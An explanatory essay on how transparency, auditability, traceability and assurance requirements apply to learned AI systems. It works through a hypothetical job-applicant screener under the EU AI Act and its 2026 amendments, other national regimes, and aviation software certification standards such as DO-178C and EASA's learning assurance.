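# Transparency, auditability and accountability requirements for high-impact software, and whether learned AI systems can meet them

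## What high-impact software must show, and what changes when its behaviour is learned

High-impact software is software whose errors can deprive people of life, health, liberty, livelihood or access to essential services. It controls aircraft and radiation doses, decides loans and sorts job applications. The organisations that make and use it must produce evidence of what it should do, how that was checked, what it did in a given case, and who is accountable if it causes harm. Engineers, regulators and courts developed these demands for programs that people wrote line by line. Much high-impact software now has a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data, and it is far from obvious that the same demands can be applied to it.

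Suppose an employer receives 100,000 job applications a year and buys an applicant screener from a vendor, which trained it on past applications and recruiters' decisions about them. The screener scores each new application. About a fifth score above a cutoff and go to a human recruiter, and the other 80,000 or so applicants receive a rejection email. Recruiters can retrieve rejected applications, but they rarely look because there are so many. If 1% of the rejections are wrong, the screener wrongly turns away about 800 people a year. Under European law, the vendor is the "provider" and the employer is the "deployer".

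### Six terms and one rejection

Suppose the screener rejects one applicant. Six terms come up in arguments about what the vendor and the employer owe her, and each corresponds to a different question about the rejection.

| Term | Question about the rejection | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | What does each person involved get to know? | A notice for the applicant, instructions for the employer, technical files for a regulator |
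| Auditability | Can anyone but the vendor check the vendor's claims? | Access to the model, logs and test data, and a standard to check them against |
| Accountability | Who must answer for it, and what happens to them? | An identified organisation, someone entitled to question it, and real consequences |
| Traceability | Which requirement, design choice, data and test lie behind it? | Documented links that an engineer can follow in both directions |
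| Provenance | Where did the data and the model come from? | Records of origin, ownership, licence, collection, labelling and processing |
| Assurance | Why trust the screener with this decision at all? | Planned work, done before and during use, that justifies confidence in it |

People, including legislators, use transparency, explainability and auditability loosely. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in the commentary *Transparency Obligations*, defines transparency broadly enough to include traceability and explainability. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) separates the terms. It defines transparency as the availability of information about a system, explainability as making the system's workings understandable to humans, and auditability as the capacity for independent evaluation against set standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable.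 The distinction matters in practice because a vendor can publish forty pages about its screener and still refuse to let outsiders test it, while an auditor bound to confidentiality might check everything without applicants learning anything.

Accountability needs people as well as documents. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain itself, and the forum can question it, judge it and perhaps impose sanctions. Anyone setting up such a relation has to settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. For the screener, the forum might be a regulator, a tribunal or the applicant, and the actor can be the vendor or the employer. The screener cannot be the actor because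 it has no obligations and nothing to lose from sanctions, so Cooper and colleagues object to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms".

Provenance and traceability overlap more. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) defines provenance as where a thing came from and traceability as how things relate. It cites a software engineering standard that defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish relationships among such things as requirements, system elements and verifications. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) widens this to include how and for what purpose people created the system. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes research on "decision provenance" as tracing a decision's inputs and after-effects across components and organisations, instead of inspecting the model alone. This wider view is useful here because our applicant may have lost out when a file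 converter dropped her last job from a two-column CV, before the model received anything.

Assurance is the broadest of the six. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow a distinction from business accounting. They use "audit" for an examination mainly of outcomes, mostly after deployment, while "assurance" also covers the process that produced those outcomes and continues throughout the system's life. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for all of this. "Assurance level" also has more than one meaning. In aviation, it is a grade that sets how much evidence a component needs, based on how bad its failure would be, while in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) it describes how confident an auditor is in the conclusions.

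### A written program and a trained model

Suppose the vendor had written the screener by hand. One rule might reject any application that lists no crane licence when the job requires one. An auditor could trace that rule to a written requirement, find its line of code, and test that it works. In the NASA paper *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe defines correctness in general terms. A system is correct if, whenever it runs from a state where the initial conditions ψ hold, it finishes in a state where the requirement φ holds. Anyone who can write φ can also work out what counts as misbehaviour.

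To build the learned version, the vendor gathers example pairs (x, y), where x is an old application turned into numbers and y is 1 if a recruiter advanced it and 0 if not. Engineers choose the form of a function f that turns x into a score using many adjustable values, called weights, which start out more or less arbitrary. A training procedure computes f(x) for a batch of examples, measures how far the scores are from the y values, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The engineers then test the result on examples they held back and, if they are satisfied, freeze the weights and ship them. Running the frozen model on a new application is called inference. In a system like this, the weights change only when the vendor trains again.

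The system includes plenty of ordinary code, which the vendor can trace and test in the usual way, but the hiring criteria are not in that code. They are spread over the weights, and the weights came from the examples, which is what Goodloe means by "the data is the algorithm". No single weight stands for the crane licence. The examples record what recruiters did and do not define a good employee, so a model that fits them perfectly will reproduce the recruiters' decisions, including their prejudices.

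The fitting process also adds some arbitrariness. Cooper and colleagues describe experiments on tumour detection in which researchers kept the model design, data and training algorithm fixed and changed only the order of the examples. The resulting models differed surprisingly in performance. Two screeners trained the same way could plausibly disagree about borderline applicants.

If the vendor builds on a large language model, "the program" is harder to define. According to Azarang, the system's behaviour then depends on the model version, the written instructions, the documents the system retrieves, the tools it can call and the runtime settings, and each of these can change while the source code stays the same. If the vendor fixes all of them, a record of the source code is enough again.

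The difficulty of specifying what a learned system must do depends at least as much on the task as on the use of learning. Goodloe asks what a specification of a hummingbird would look like, given only gigabytes of bird pictures, and has no answer. Engineers already know how to build aircraft collision avoidance conventionally, so they can write down what a learned version must do and check it. "Promising applicant" is closer to the hummingbird, because it has no agreed specification either. A programmer writing that screener by hand would have had to invent one and put it in the code, where a colleague or a court could read it and object, but a vendor who trains the screener can skip that step.

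### Barriers and criteria older than the current systems

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, writing about conventional software, described four barriers to accountability in computing. The 2022 paper by Cooper and colleagues, which she co-wrote, re-examines each barrier for learned systems.

She called one barrier "many hands". Companies build software in teams, using modules that other companies wrote and hardware that others made, so the person whose action most visibly caused a harm often did not make the decision behind it. Learning adds more people to this chain of contributors. A hiring screener may involve the firm that trained an underlying model, the people who labelled the data, the vendor who adapted the model and the manager who set the cutoff. The maker of a general-purpose model may never have considered hiring. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing harm through such a chain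 as a technical challenge that people can address, and having many contributors does not make the origin of a harm unknowable in principle.

Bugs are a barrier to accountability because the industry treats them as inevitable, and nobody is at fault for an inevitable error. As tools improve, though, an error that was once unavoidable can become negligent. The excuse is more plausible for learned systems, because some misclassification is inherent in statistical methods. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with 94% expected accuracy. When it misses a tumour, the developers can reply that they expected some misses.

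Blaming the computer also hides who is responsible. Once people have one explanation for a harm ("the system rejected you"), they stop looking for the humans behind it. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. An error rate is easy to blame, even though people decided that 94% was good enough and chose to use the detector on patients. Northpointe, which sold a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, responded to findings of racial bias by pointing out, correctly, that different mathematical definitions of fairness conflict, but it had still chosen among them.

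The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim responsibility for them in the licence. Trade secrecy also keeps independent auditors out. Cooper and colleagues add that manufacturers blame users for misusing a system whose proper use the manufacturers never made clear. They also distinguish accountability, which means answering for a harm, from liability, which means compensating the victim. Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, can get a victim compensated even when so many people contributed to the harm that blame is impossible to assign.

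In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) ask what an algorithm must offer if it takes over work with a social dimension. They list transparency, auditability, predictability, incorruptibility, responsibility and "a tendency to not make innocent victims scream with helpless frustration". They imagine a bank whose mortgage algorithm never receives applicants' race, yet approves fewer and fewer black applicants. Finding out why may be nearly impossible if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, but with a decision tree, an auditor might discover that it relies on addresses in poor neighbourhoods.

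Some items on their list have no counterpart among the six terms above. They use "predictability" to mean that the people an algorithm governs can foresee what it will do. Courts follow precedent for a similar reason, so that people can write contracts knowing how a judge will read them. An applicant deciding whether to take a course likewise needs to know whether it will count. They use "incorruptibility" to mean resistance to people who search for exploitable flaws, such as a smuggler trying to get past a luggage scanner or an applicant who has heard which phrases score well. The item about frustration applies to an applicant who is turned down by every employer and can't get a reason from anyone. On responsibility, they point out that an official who overrides the machine takes the blame if the override goes wrong, and so has a strong incentive to leave the machine's decision alone. The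 recruiters with their reject pile have the same incentive.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky present the list as criteria that already apply to humans who perform social functions. Both learned systems and conventional programs can fall short of these criteria. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, injured and killed patients because of faults in its hand-written software. Ethics Unwrapped discusses the case alongside Nissenbaum's four barriers and notes that the US Food and Drug Administration afterwards restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment. The British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which helped to convict innocent people, was also conventional software. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, observes that software has far more defects than other engineered products, and that mathematical limits can make even a hand-written program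 impossible to examine fully unless its designers plan for examination.

Nobody can inspect how a human recruiter forms an impression from a CV either, and human deciders make mistakes and carry biases, conscious or not (Blog of the APA, 2023). The same article calls the sales pitch that computers remove this fallibility often a lie, since systems learn from the records those people left. The screener should therefore be compared with both the recruiters it replaces and the program the vendor might otherwise have written. An investigator can rerun a frozen model on the same CV a thousand times with only the name changed, which is impossible with a recruiter. On the other hand, thirty recruiters have different blind spots, so an applicant who meets one may escape it at the next firm, whereas a single model applies its blind spot to all 100,000 applications and to those of every other employer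 who bought it.

Kroll goes further and argues that no system is wholly inscrutable. Whoever deploys one has decided that it is fit for a purpose, and others can demand and test the reasons for that decision. Kroll considers it malpractice to deploy a system without adequate reasons. This seems right about what the vendor and the employer owe, but it helps the individual applicant less, because she may still not know why the screener rejected her even if there are good reasons to trust it in general.

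### What a regulator, an applicant and a court would want

A regulator's interest is in all 100,000 applications. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance treats tools that rank candidates as high-risk even where recruiters can override them, because the rankings remain a primary input to the decision. The Act's rules on instructions for use, which the European Commission's *Article 13* page reproduces, give a fair idea of the minimum. The provider must tell the deployer:

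- what the system is for, how accurate it proved in testing, and which foreseeable circumstances could change that;
- where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups and what data went into training and testing it;
- how humans should oversee it and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs.

A regulator would want all of this, as well as the test results behind the accuracy figure, the origin of the training data, the rates at which the screener advanced women compared with men and older applicants compared with younger ones, and someone's written reason for the cutoff.

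The applicant wants to know whether software rejected her in this case, and whose software it was. She also wants to know what information about her it used, so that she can spot the missing job, what the main reasons were, and how to get a person to look again. She would like to know whether people like her do worse in general too, which her own file cannot show. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a guide to European law, notes that regulators have considerable powers to request information, affected people have some rights to it, and the general public has only a limited right. It adds that an organisation cannot disclose what it does not have. An employer that bought the screener without securing access to reasons and logs can tell her little, even if it is willing to.

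A court usually examines a rejection last, perhaps years later, when the vendor may have replaced the model several times, so it needs records that let it reconstruct the decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a bank's chatbot steers a customer to an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which model version was live, which instructions and settings were active, who approved the release and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. The paper reports that in many current deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. A court examining the screener would need the same information, along with the application as it arrived and as the model received it, the score, that day's cutoff and what the recruiter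 did next. To decide who should pay, it would also need the contract between vendor and employer, and evidence of what each knew about the screener's errors at the time.

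## Deciding which duties apply and who holds them

The vendor and the employer can't prepare evidence until they know which laws cover the screener and which party must do what. They should first write down what the screener is for, then estimate how much harm it could do, then find the laws and standards that apply to that use and that harm, and finally assign each duty to someone. Starting from the list of laws tends to go wrong because most of the legal tests depend on the intended use.

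### Stating the intended use

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider sets a system's intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the definition includes what the provider says in the instructions for use, the technical documentation and the sales material. If a vendor promises in its brochure that the system will find the best candidates, that promise counts even if the manual describes a filing aid.

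A usable statement for the screener might read: "It scores applications for warehouse and crane jobs in Ireland from CVs in English, and the employer rejects those below the cutoff without a person reading them." The automatic rejection affects the grade more than any other detail in the statement. The vendor must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as an employer using the scores to decide promotions.

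According to a summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification allow a system to be classed as high-risk before anyone has used it. Under the draft, several AI systems are assessed as a whole if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. This affects the file converter that may have dropped our applicant's last job. A converter sold alone does clerical work, but as part of the screener it influences who gets rejected.

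### Grading the harm

Aviation engineers, car makers and medical device makers grade software by the harm its failure could do to people. Aviation's assurance levels run from A, for a failure that could be catastrophic, to E, for one with no effect on safety. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E.

The road vehicle standard ISO 26262 grades hazards by how severe the injuries could be (S, from 1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (E, 1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver to avoid the harm (C, 1 to 3). Its lookup table is equivalent to adding the three scores. A total of 10 gives the strictest grade, D, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Unprovoked full braking on a motorway could score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. If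 the same fault could arise only in a very rare situation, the total would be 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, and the grade would fall from D to A. IEC 62304 sorts medical software into three classes, according to whether a failure could cause no injury, non-serious injury, or death or serious injury.

The screener would get the lowest grade on any of these scales, because a wrong rejection injures nobody. The scales were made for physical harm and rate what one failure could do, whereas the screener does moderate harm to about 800 people a year. They also apply only to failures, and a screener that faithfully copies recruiters' prejudices has not malfunctioned. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and the car industry wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when a system works as built but, say, misreads an unusual road scene.

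Article 7 of the AI Act has better questions for harms like these, although they are meant for the Commission to use when it adds to the list of high-risk uses. They include how widely the system is used, whether the people affected can opt out, how much weaker their position is than the deployer's, and how easily the outcome can be reversed. Applicants are vulnerable on all four counts. There are 100,000 of them a year, they can't ask for a different process, and by the time anyone finds a mistake, the job has probably gone to someone else.

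### Finding the regimes that apply

The AI Act covers providers anywhere that sell into the EU, deployers based there, and providers and deployers elsewhere if someone uses their system's output in the EU. It excludes military and national security systems, systems built solely for research, and personal use. It covers only software that infers how to produce its output, so the hand-written screener from the previous section would probably fall outside it.

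An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it is a safety component of a product on the Act's list, or is such a product itself, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law of July 2026, narrowed what counts as a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, which excludes AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or other non-safety purposes. However, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, a learned scheduler that shortens the wait for a lift is out of scope unless a fault in it could move the lift while the doors are open. The change therefore seems modest, because a provider can't exclude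 a component by stating a non-safety purpose if its failure would be dangerous.

Aircraft, cars and trains are in a separate part of the product list. The high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products in that part, and sector laws are supposed to adopt corresponding ones. The 2026 amendments also moved machinery there, which the law firm Cooley says removed an overlap between two sets of rules.

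The screener is high-risk under the Act's other list, Annex III, which covers specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The employment entry expressly includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they do a narrow procedural task or prepare material for someone else's assessment. However, systems that profile people cannot be exempt, and the screener profiles applicants by scoring their suitability for a job. A vendor that does rely on an exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. Cooley reports that the Commission proposed to drop this registration duty and that the Parliament and the member states refused.

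The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, governs US federal agencies' own use of AI and doesn't apply to private employers. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The agency must then test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, keep human oversight and offer a way to appeal. If the agency can't comply, it must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. A federal agency that hired with our screener would almost certainly have to meet these requirements, since for 80,000 applicants the score is the only basis for the decision.

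South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, defines "high-impact" AI as AI in a listed field, such as energy, health care, hiring or loan screening, that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. The operator must check whether its system qualifies, and can ask the science ministry to confirm. Most of the duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services built on it, so an employer that only buys hiring software may count as a user and not have these duties.

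US bank regulators grade duties by how much a model matters to the bank. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. It is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, which should judge each model's "materiality" by its exposure (how much its output matters to business decisions, measured for example by the size of a loan portfolio) and its purpose (such as managing financial risk or meeting regulatory requirements). The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new, but the accounting firm KPMG reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on them. The guidance is not itself enforceable, though examiners can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

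Suppose the employer is a large American bank. The screener uses statistical methods to turn data into a numerical estimate, so it probably counts as a model, unless the vendor built it on a generative model. But the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. Because a hiring tool doesn't manage loans or measure financial risk, the bank could reasonably call it immaterial, and then might need only to identify it and monitor its performance. Harm to wrongly rejected applicants would count only if it led to financial losses for the bank, for instance through lawsuits. The same screener must meet seven articles of requirements in Europe, while the bank's credit model would get close scrutiny under both the European rules and the American guidance.

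| Regime | What decides the grade | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A listed use, or a safety role in a regulated product | Harmful uses that nobody listed |
| M-25-21 | Whether the output is a principal basis for a decision about rights or safety | Private organisations, and outputs that only nudge an official |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | A listed field plus a significant effect | Fields off the list |
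| US bank guidance | The model's importance to the bank | Harm to others that costs the bank nothing |
| Aviation, vehicle and medical standards | Physical harm from a failure | Lost livelihoods, and harm without malfunction |

A vendor can grade its system by use before knowing how the system fails, which may be hard to predict for a learned system. But grading by use is crude. A tool that ranks tenants for private landlords isn't in Annex III unless it also scores their credit, although losing a home is at least as bad as missing out on a job. A listed use also gets the same requirements whether the system screens 50 people or 100,000. I expect a careful team to use the legal list to set its minimum duties, and its own estimate of harm to decide how much evidence to gather beyond those duties.

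### What Articles 9 to 15 require

The Act's core requirements for a high-risk system fall on the provider, but most have a counterpart among the deployer's duties.

| Article | The vendor must | The employer must |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find, evaluate and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | Report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if the system may present a risk |
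| 10, data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and examine them for bias | Ensure that inputs under its control are relevant and representative |
| 11, technical documentation | Complete the file before sale and keep it up to date | (No direct counterpart) |
| 12, record-keeping | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls |
| 13, instructions | Explain the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and risks | Use the system as instructed |
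| 14, human oversight | Design it so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and declare the accuracy | Monitor the system in operation |

Article 9 requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand, but doesn't give any thresholds. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and accuracy must be "appropriate". A vendor can't tell from this wording whether its system is good enough if 1% of its rejections are wrong. The law could hardly set one figure for screeners, exam graders and border checks, so someone else has to set the figures, and for now that is usually the vendor.

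The vendor also checks the result. For every Annex III area except biometrics, the Act prescribes "internal control", in which the vendor verifies that its quality management system complies, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the system. No outside body needs to see the screener before it goes on sale, though regulators can demand the documentation afterwards. The Commission can require outside assessment later.

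### Assigning each duty

The vendor, as provider, also needs a quality management system, must keep the documentation for ten years after putting the screener on the market, and must correct or withdraw the screener if it does not comply. The employer must inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and must tell applicants that such a system is being used on them. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that score people's credit or price life and health insurance must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. Other private employers generally don't have to, so a bank needs this assessment for its loan model but may not need one for its hiring.

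If the vendor built the screener on another firm's model, the two firms must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Suppliers that release their tools or components publicly under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model.

These roles can change. Under Article 25, the employer becomes the provider, with all of the provider's duties, if it does any of the following:

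- It puts its own name or trademark on the screener.
- It makes a substantial modification, meaning a change that the vendor's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the purpose. Retraining the screener on its own recruiters' decisions could qualify.
- It takes a system that was not high-risk and gives it a high-risk purpose.

An employer that builds a screener for its own use is provider and deployer from the start.

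The last item on the list is the easiest to trigger by accident. A personnel manager might ask the company's general-purpose AI assistant to rank 300 CVs, find the result useful and make it routine. The company has then arguably become the provider of a high-risk system, without a technical file, test results or any knowledge of what data went into the model. Normally the original provider would have to hand over documentation and explain known weaknesses. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which it can easily do in its terms of use. The employer would then have to produce evidence that it has no right under the Act to obtain. It should check this before the first ranking, because afterwards its realistic choices are to stop or to buy a system intended for hiring.

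### The 2026 dates and the unfinished standards

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus moved these dates to **2 December 2027** and **2 August 2028** respectively. Other parts of the Act, including most of the rules on telling people they are dealing with a chatbot, kept their August 2026 date.

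Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The amending law applies this exemption to a type and model rather than to individual copies, so if the vendor lawfully sells one copy of the screener in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design without meeting the requirements. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. This deadline is in the article on systems already on the market, so a new system that an authority first puts into service in 2029 should have to comply at once, although Cooley presents the deadline as applying to all systems intended for public authorities.

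The legislators' main reason for the delay was that the standards were late. A harmonised standard turns legal wording into technical specifications. According to the European Commission, once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a system that follows it is presumed to comply with the law, and public authorities bear the burden of proving otherwise. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

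So far the list contains one standard for high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal published its reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. The standard mainly supports Article 17, which concerns how the provider runs its organisation. It can help the vendor show that it has a procedure for testing the screener, but not that the screener passed. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect when it declares that it "changes everything". The older international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which some vendors advertise, is no substitute, because the Commission considers its goals and definitions out of line with the Act.

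In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, still listed the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, bias, datasets and cybersecurity as drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the risk management draft had gone out for comment only in May. To save time, the standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on any draft whose consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has identified transparency as an unresolved problem, in a case where the complainant objected that outsiders could not see the drafting committee's agendas, minutes or membership.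 A lack of transparency is awkward in a process that produces rules on transparency, and it would be more serious if those rules ended up deciding how much bias is acceptable in hiring.

### Arguments over the delay

The Parliament and the Council argue that starting in August 2026 would have raised costs without making the duties effective. Standards, alternative guidance and many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late. A vendor would have had to guess what "sufficiently representative" means, build its evidence around the guess, and perhaps rebuild it when the standard came out. Small vendors would have suffered most because they can least afford to do the work twice.

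The first argument against the delay is its effect on the people the system judges in the meantime. Over the 16 months, our screener would wrongly reject roughly 1,070 applicants. The Act would not have prevented most of those errors, but it would have required the vendor to look for them and the employer to monitor the system. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her will struggle to use either. The delay also lets more systems onto the market under the lenient rule for existing designs. Finally, standards were never a legal precondition, because a vendor can describe its own way of meeting the requirements. For the screener, it may use internal control with or without a standard.

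The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. The final law has fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but could leave everyone facing a deadline without finished standards in late 2027 if the drafts are delayed again. South Korea brought its duties into force on time but promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so companies had to begin the work before they could be fined for mistakes.

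The case for delay seems good for the accuracy, data and robustness requirements, because vendors had no technical standard to measure against. It is much weaker for the simpler duties that the Omnibus also postponed. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that it uses screening software, or to put a competent person in charge of it.

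## Writing requirements and tracing them into a trained model

Once the vendor knows its duties, it has to write down what the system should do and show that the finished system does it. Civil aviation has the most explicit rules for this. Engineers wrote them for ordinary programs, and since 2019 a committee from industry, regulators and universities has been working out how to apply them to neural networks, learned models that pass their inputs through layers of simple arithmetic.

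### From a requirement to a tested line of code

Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew if they are about to land with the wheels up. Under DO-178C, software engineers turn this system requirement into a high-level software requirement, such as "sound the warning when the aircraft is below 800 feet and the landing gear is up, or when the crew presses the test button". They then write low-level requirements, which must be detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them without further information. One of these could be "turn the warning on if (A and B) or C", where A means "below 800 feet", B means "gear up" and C means "test button pressed". A programmer turns this into a line of code, and testers write tests from the requirements.

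The engineers must also keep two-way links between the requirements at each level, the code and the tests (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*). They can follow the links down to find requirements that nobody implemented or tested, and up to find code that isn't based on any requirement.

Testers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests exercised. Level C requires every statement to run at least once. Level B adds that every decision must come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, usually shortened to MC/DC, which requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the gear warning, four tests are enough:

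| Test | A: below 800 feet | B: gear up | C: test button | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | on |
| 2 | false | true | false | off |
| 3 | true | false | false | off |
| 4 | true | false | true | on |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Three tests would be too few to show this for all three conditions. They form only three pairs, so one pair would have to differ only in A, one only in B and one only in C. Going from the first test to the second, then to the third and back to the first would then change each condition exactly once, so the conditions could not return to their original values. In general, n conditions need at least n + 1 tests, far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible combinations.

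Suppose a programmer had added condition C while debugging, and no requirement mentioned it. Testers working from the requirements would leave C false in every test. Tests 1 and 2 would run every statement and produce both outcomes, so they would satisfy the coverage requirements for levels B and C, but the MC/DC measurement would show that nobody had tested condition C. Someone would then have to write the missing requirement or delete the condition. Structural coverage is valuable mainly because it can expose functions nobody intended.

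### Where the chain breaks for a neural network

Each unit in a typical neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and passes the total on, often after replacing negative totals with zero. The code for a network with a million weights can be a few short loops. Every input goes through the same loops, so a single test can run all of the code. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage. An untrained network with random weights would also score 100%, so testers can no longer use the figure to check for unintended functions.

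The links between requirements and code also fail. In the presentation *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023), an engineer at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, points out that neither a network's weights nor its lines of code represent design choices that can be traced to a specific requirement. If a network must recognise runway signs in fog, that requirement is expressed through the foggy pictures in its training data. An engineer can trace it to the file of weights, but not to particular weights within the file.

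DO-178C lets ordinary programs read tables of settings from a separate file, and a manufacturer might try to treat the weights as this kind of configuration data. The manufacturer must then verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider practical for small, simple tables and impossible for large networks.

They did find a way to meet the objectives at level D, the lowest level that has any. Engineers train the network before software development starts and give the frozen result to the programmers in place of low-level requirements. This is reasonable because a network is a list of arithmetic operations that a programmer can code directly. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so nobody has to trace them or measure how well tests cover them. Testers still have to cover the high-level requirements, which are written in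 ordinary sentences. The argument is sound, but it works only because level D requires so little. Cofer describes level D as black-box testing that doesn't address unintended functions, and this is equally true for a conventional program at that level.

### Learning assurance

For the stricter levels, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed what it calls learning assurance. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, quote its definition. In short, it is planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the learned component meets its requirements and copes with new or disturbed inputs. The work goes roughly as follows:

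1. Engineers derive requirements for the learned component from those of the system. They also define its operational design domain, the conditions under which it is meant to work.
2. They turn the domain into data requirements, such as "include images taken in fog", collect data, check the data against those requirements, and separate the examples for training from those for testing.
3. They train the network and record which data, settings and software produced each version.
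4. They test the trained network on inputs that fall between the training examples, on slightly disturbed inputs, and on inputs near the edge of the domain.
5. They freeze the weights and put the network on the aircraft's computer, using ordinary standards such as DO-178C.
6. They show that the installed network behaves like the trained one, and test the complete system.

Engineers draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and tests coming up the other. Steps 1 to 4 make one V and steps 5 and 6 make a second, so the whole process is "W-shaped".

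Step 6 is necessary because engineers train networks on powerful computers, using software that may be unsuitable for an aircraft, then move them to much smaller machines. Suppose a network raises an alarm at a score of 0.5. If the aircraft's computer stores the weights with fewer digits, a score of 0.4996 could become 0.5001 and trigger the alarm. Engineers can give both versions the same inputs and compare the outputs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft standard requires this check on the integrated system or software, because testing individual parts can't establish whether the outputs match. If the manufacturer later changes the onboard computer, it must work out which evidence to produce again.

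If a model's weights are frozen, the evidence gathered about it still applies to the model in use. In *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publisher Halldale, EASA said that it would not permit certified systems to learn during operation, and that manufacturers should retrain them offline and release updates through a documented process. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) likewise plans to start with "learned" systems, which are fixed after training, and address "learning" systems, which keep changing in operation, later.

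This process restores some traceability. An engineer can trace a requirement to the data that express it, the model version trained on those data, and the tests that version passed. If the network misreads signs in fog, she can check whether the training data included enough foggy scenes. She still can't find the weights responsible, or show that the network learned nothing else from the same pictures.

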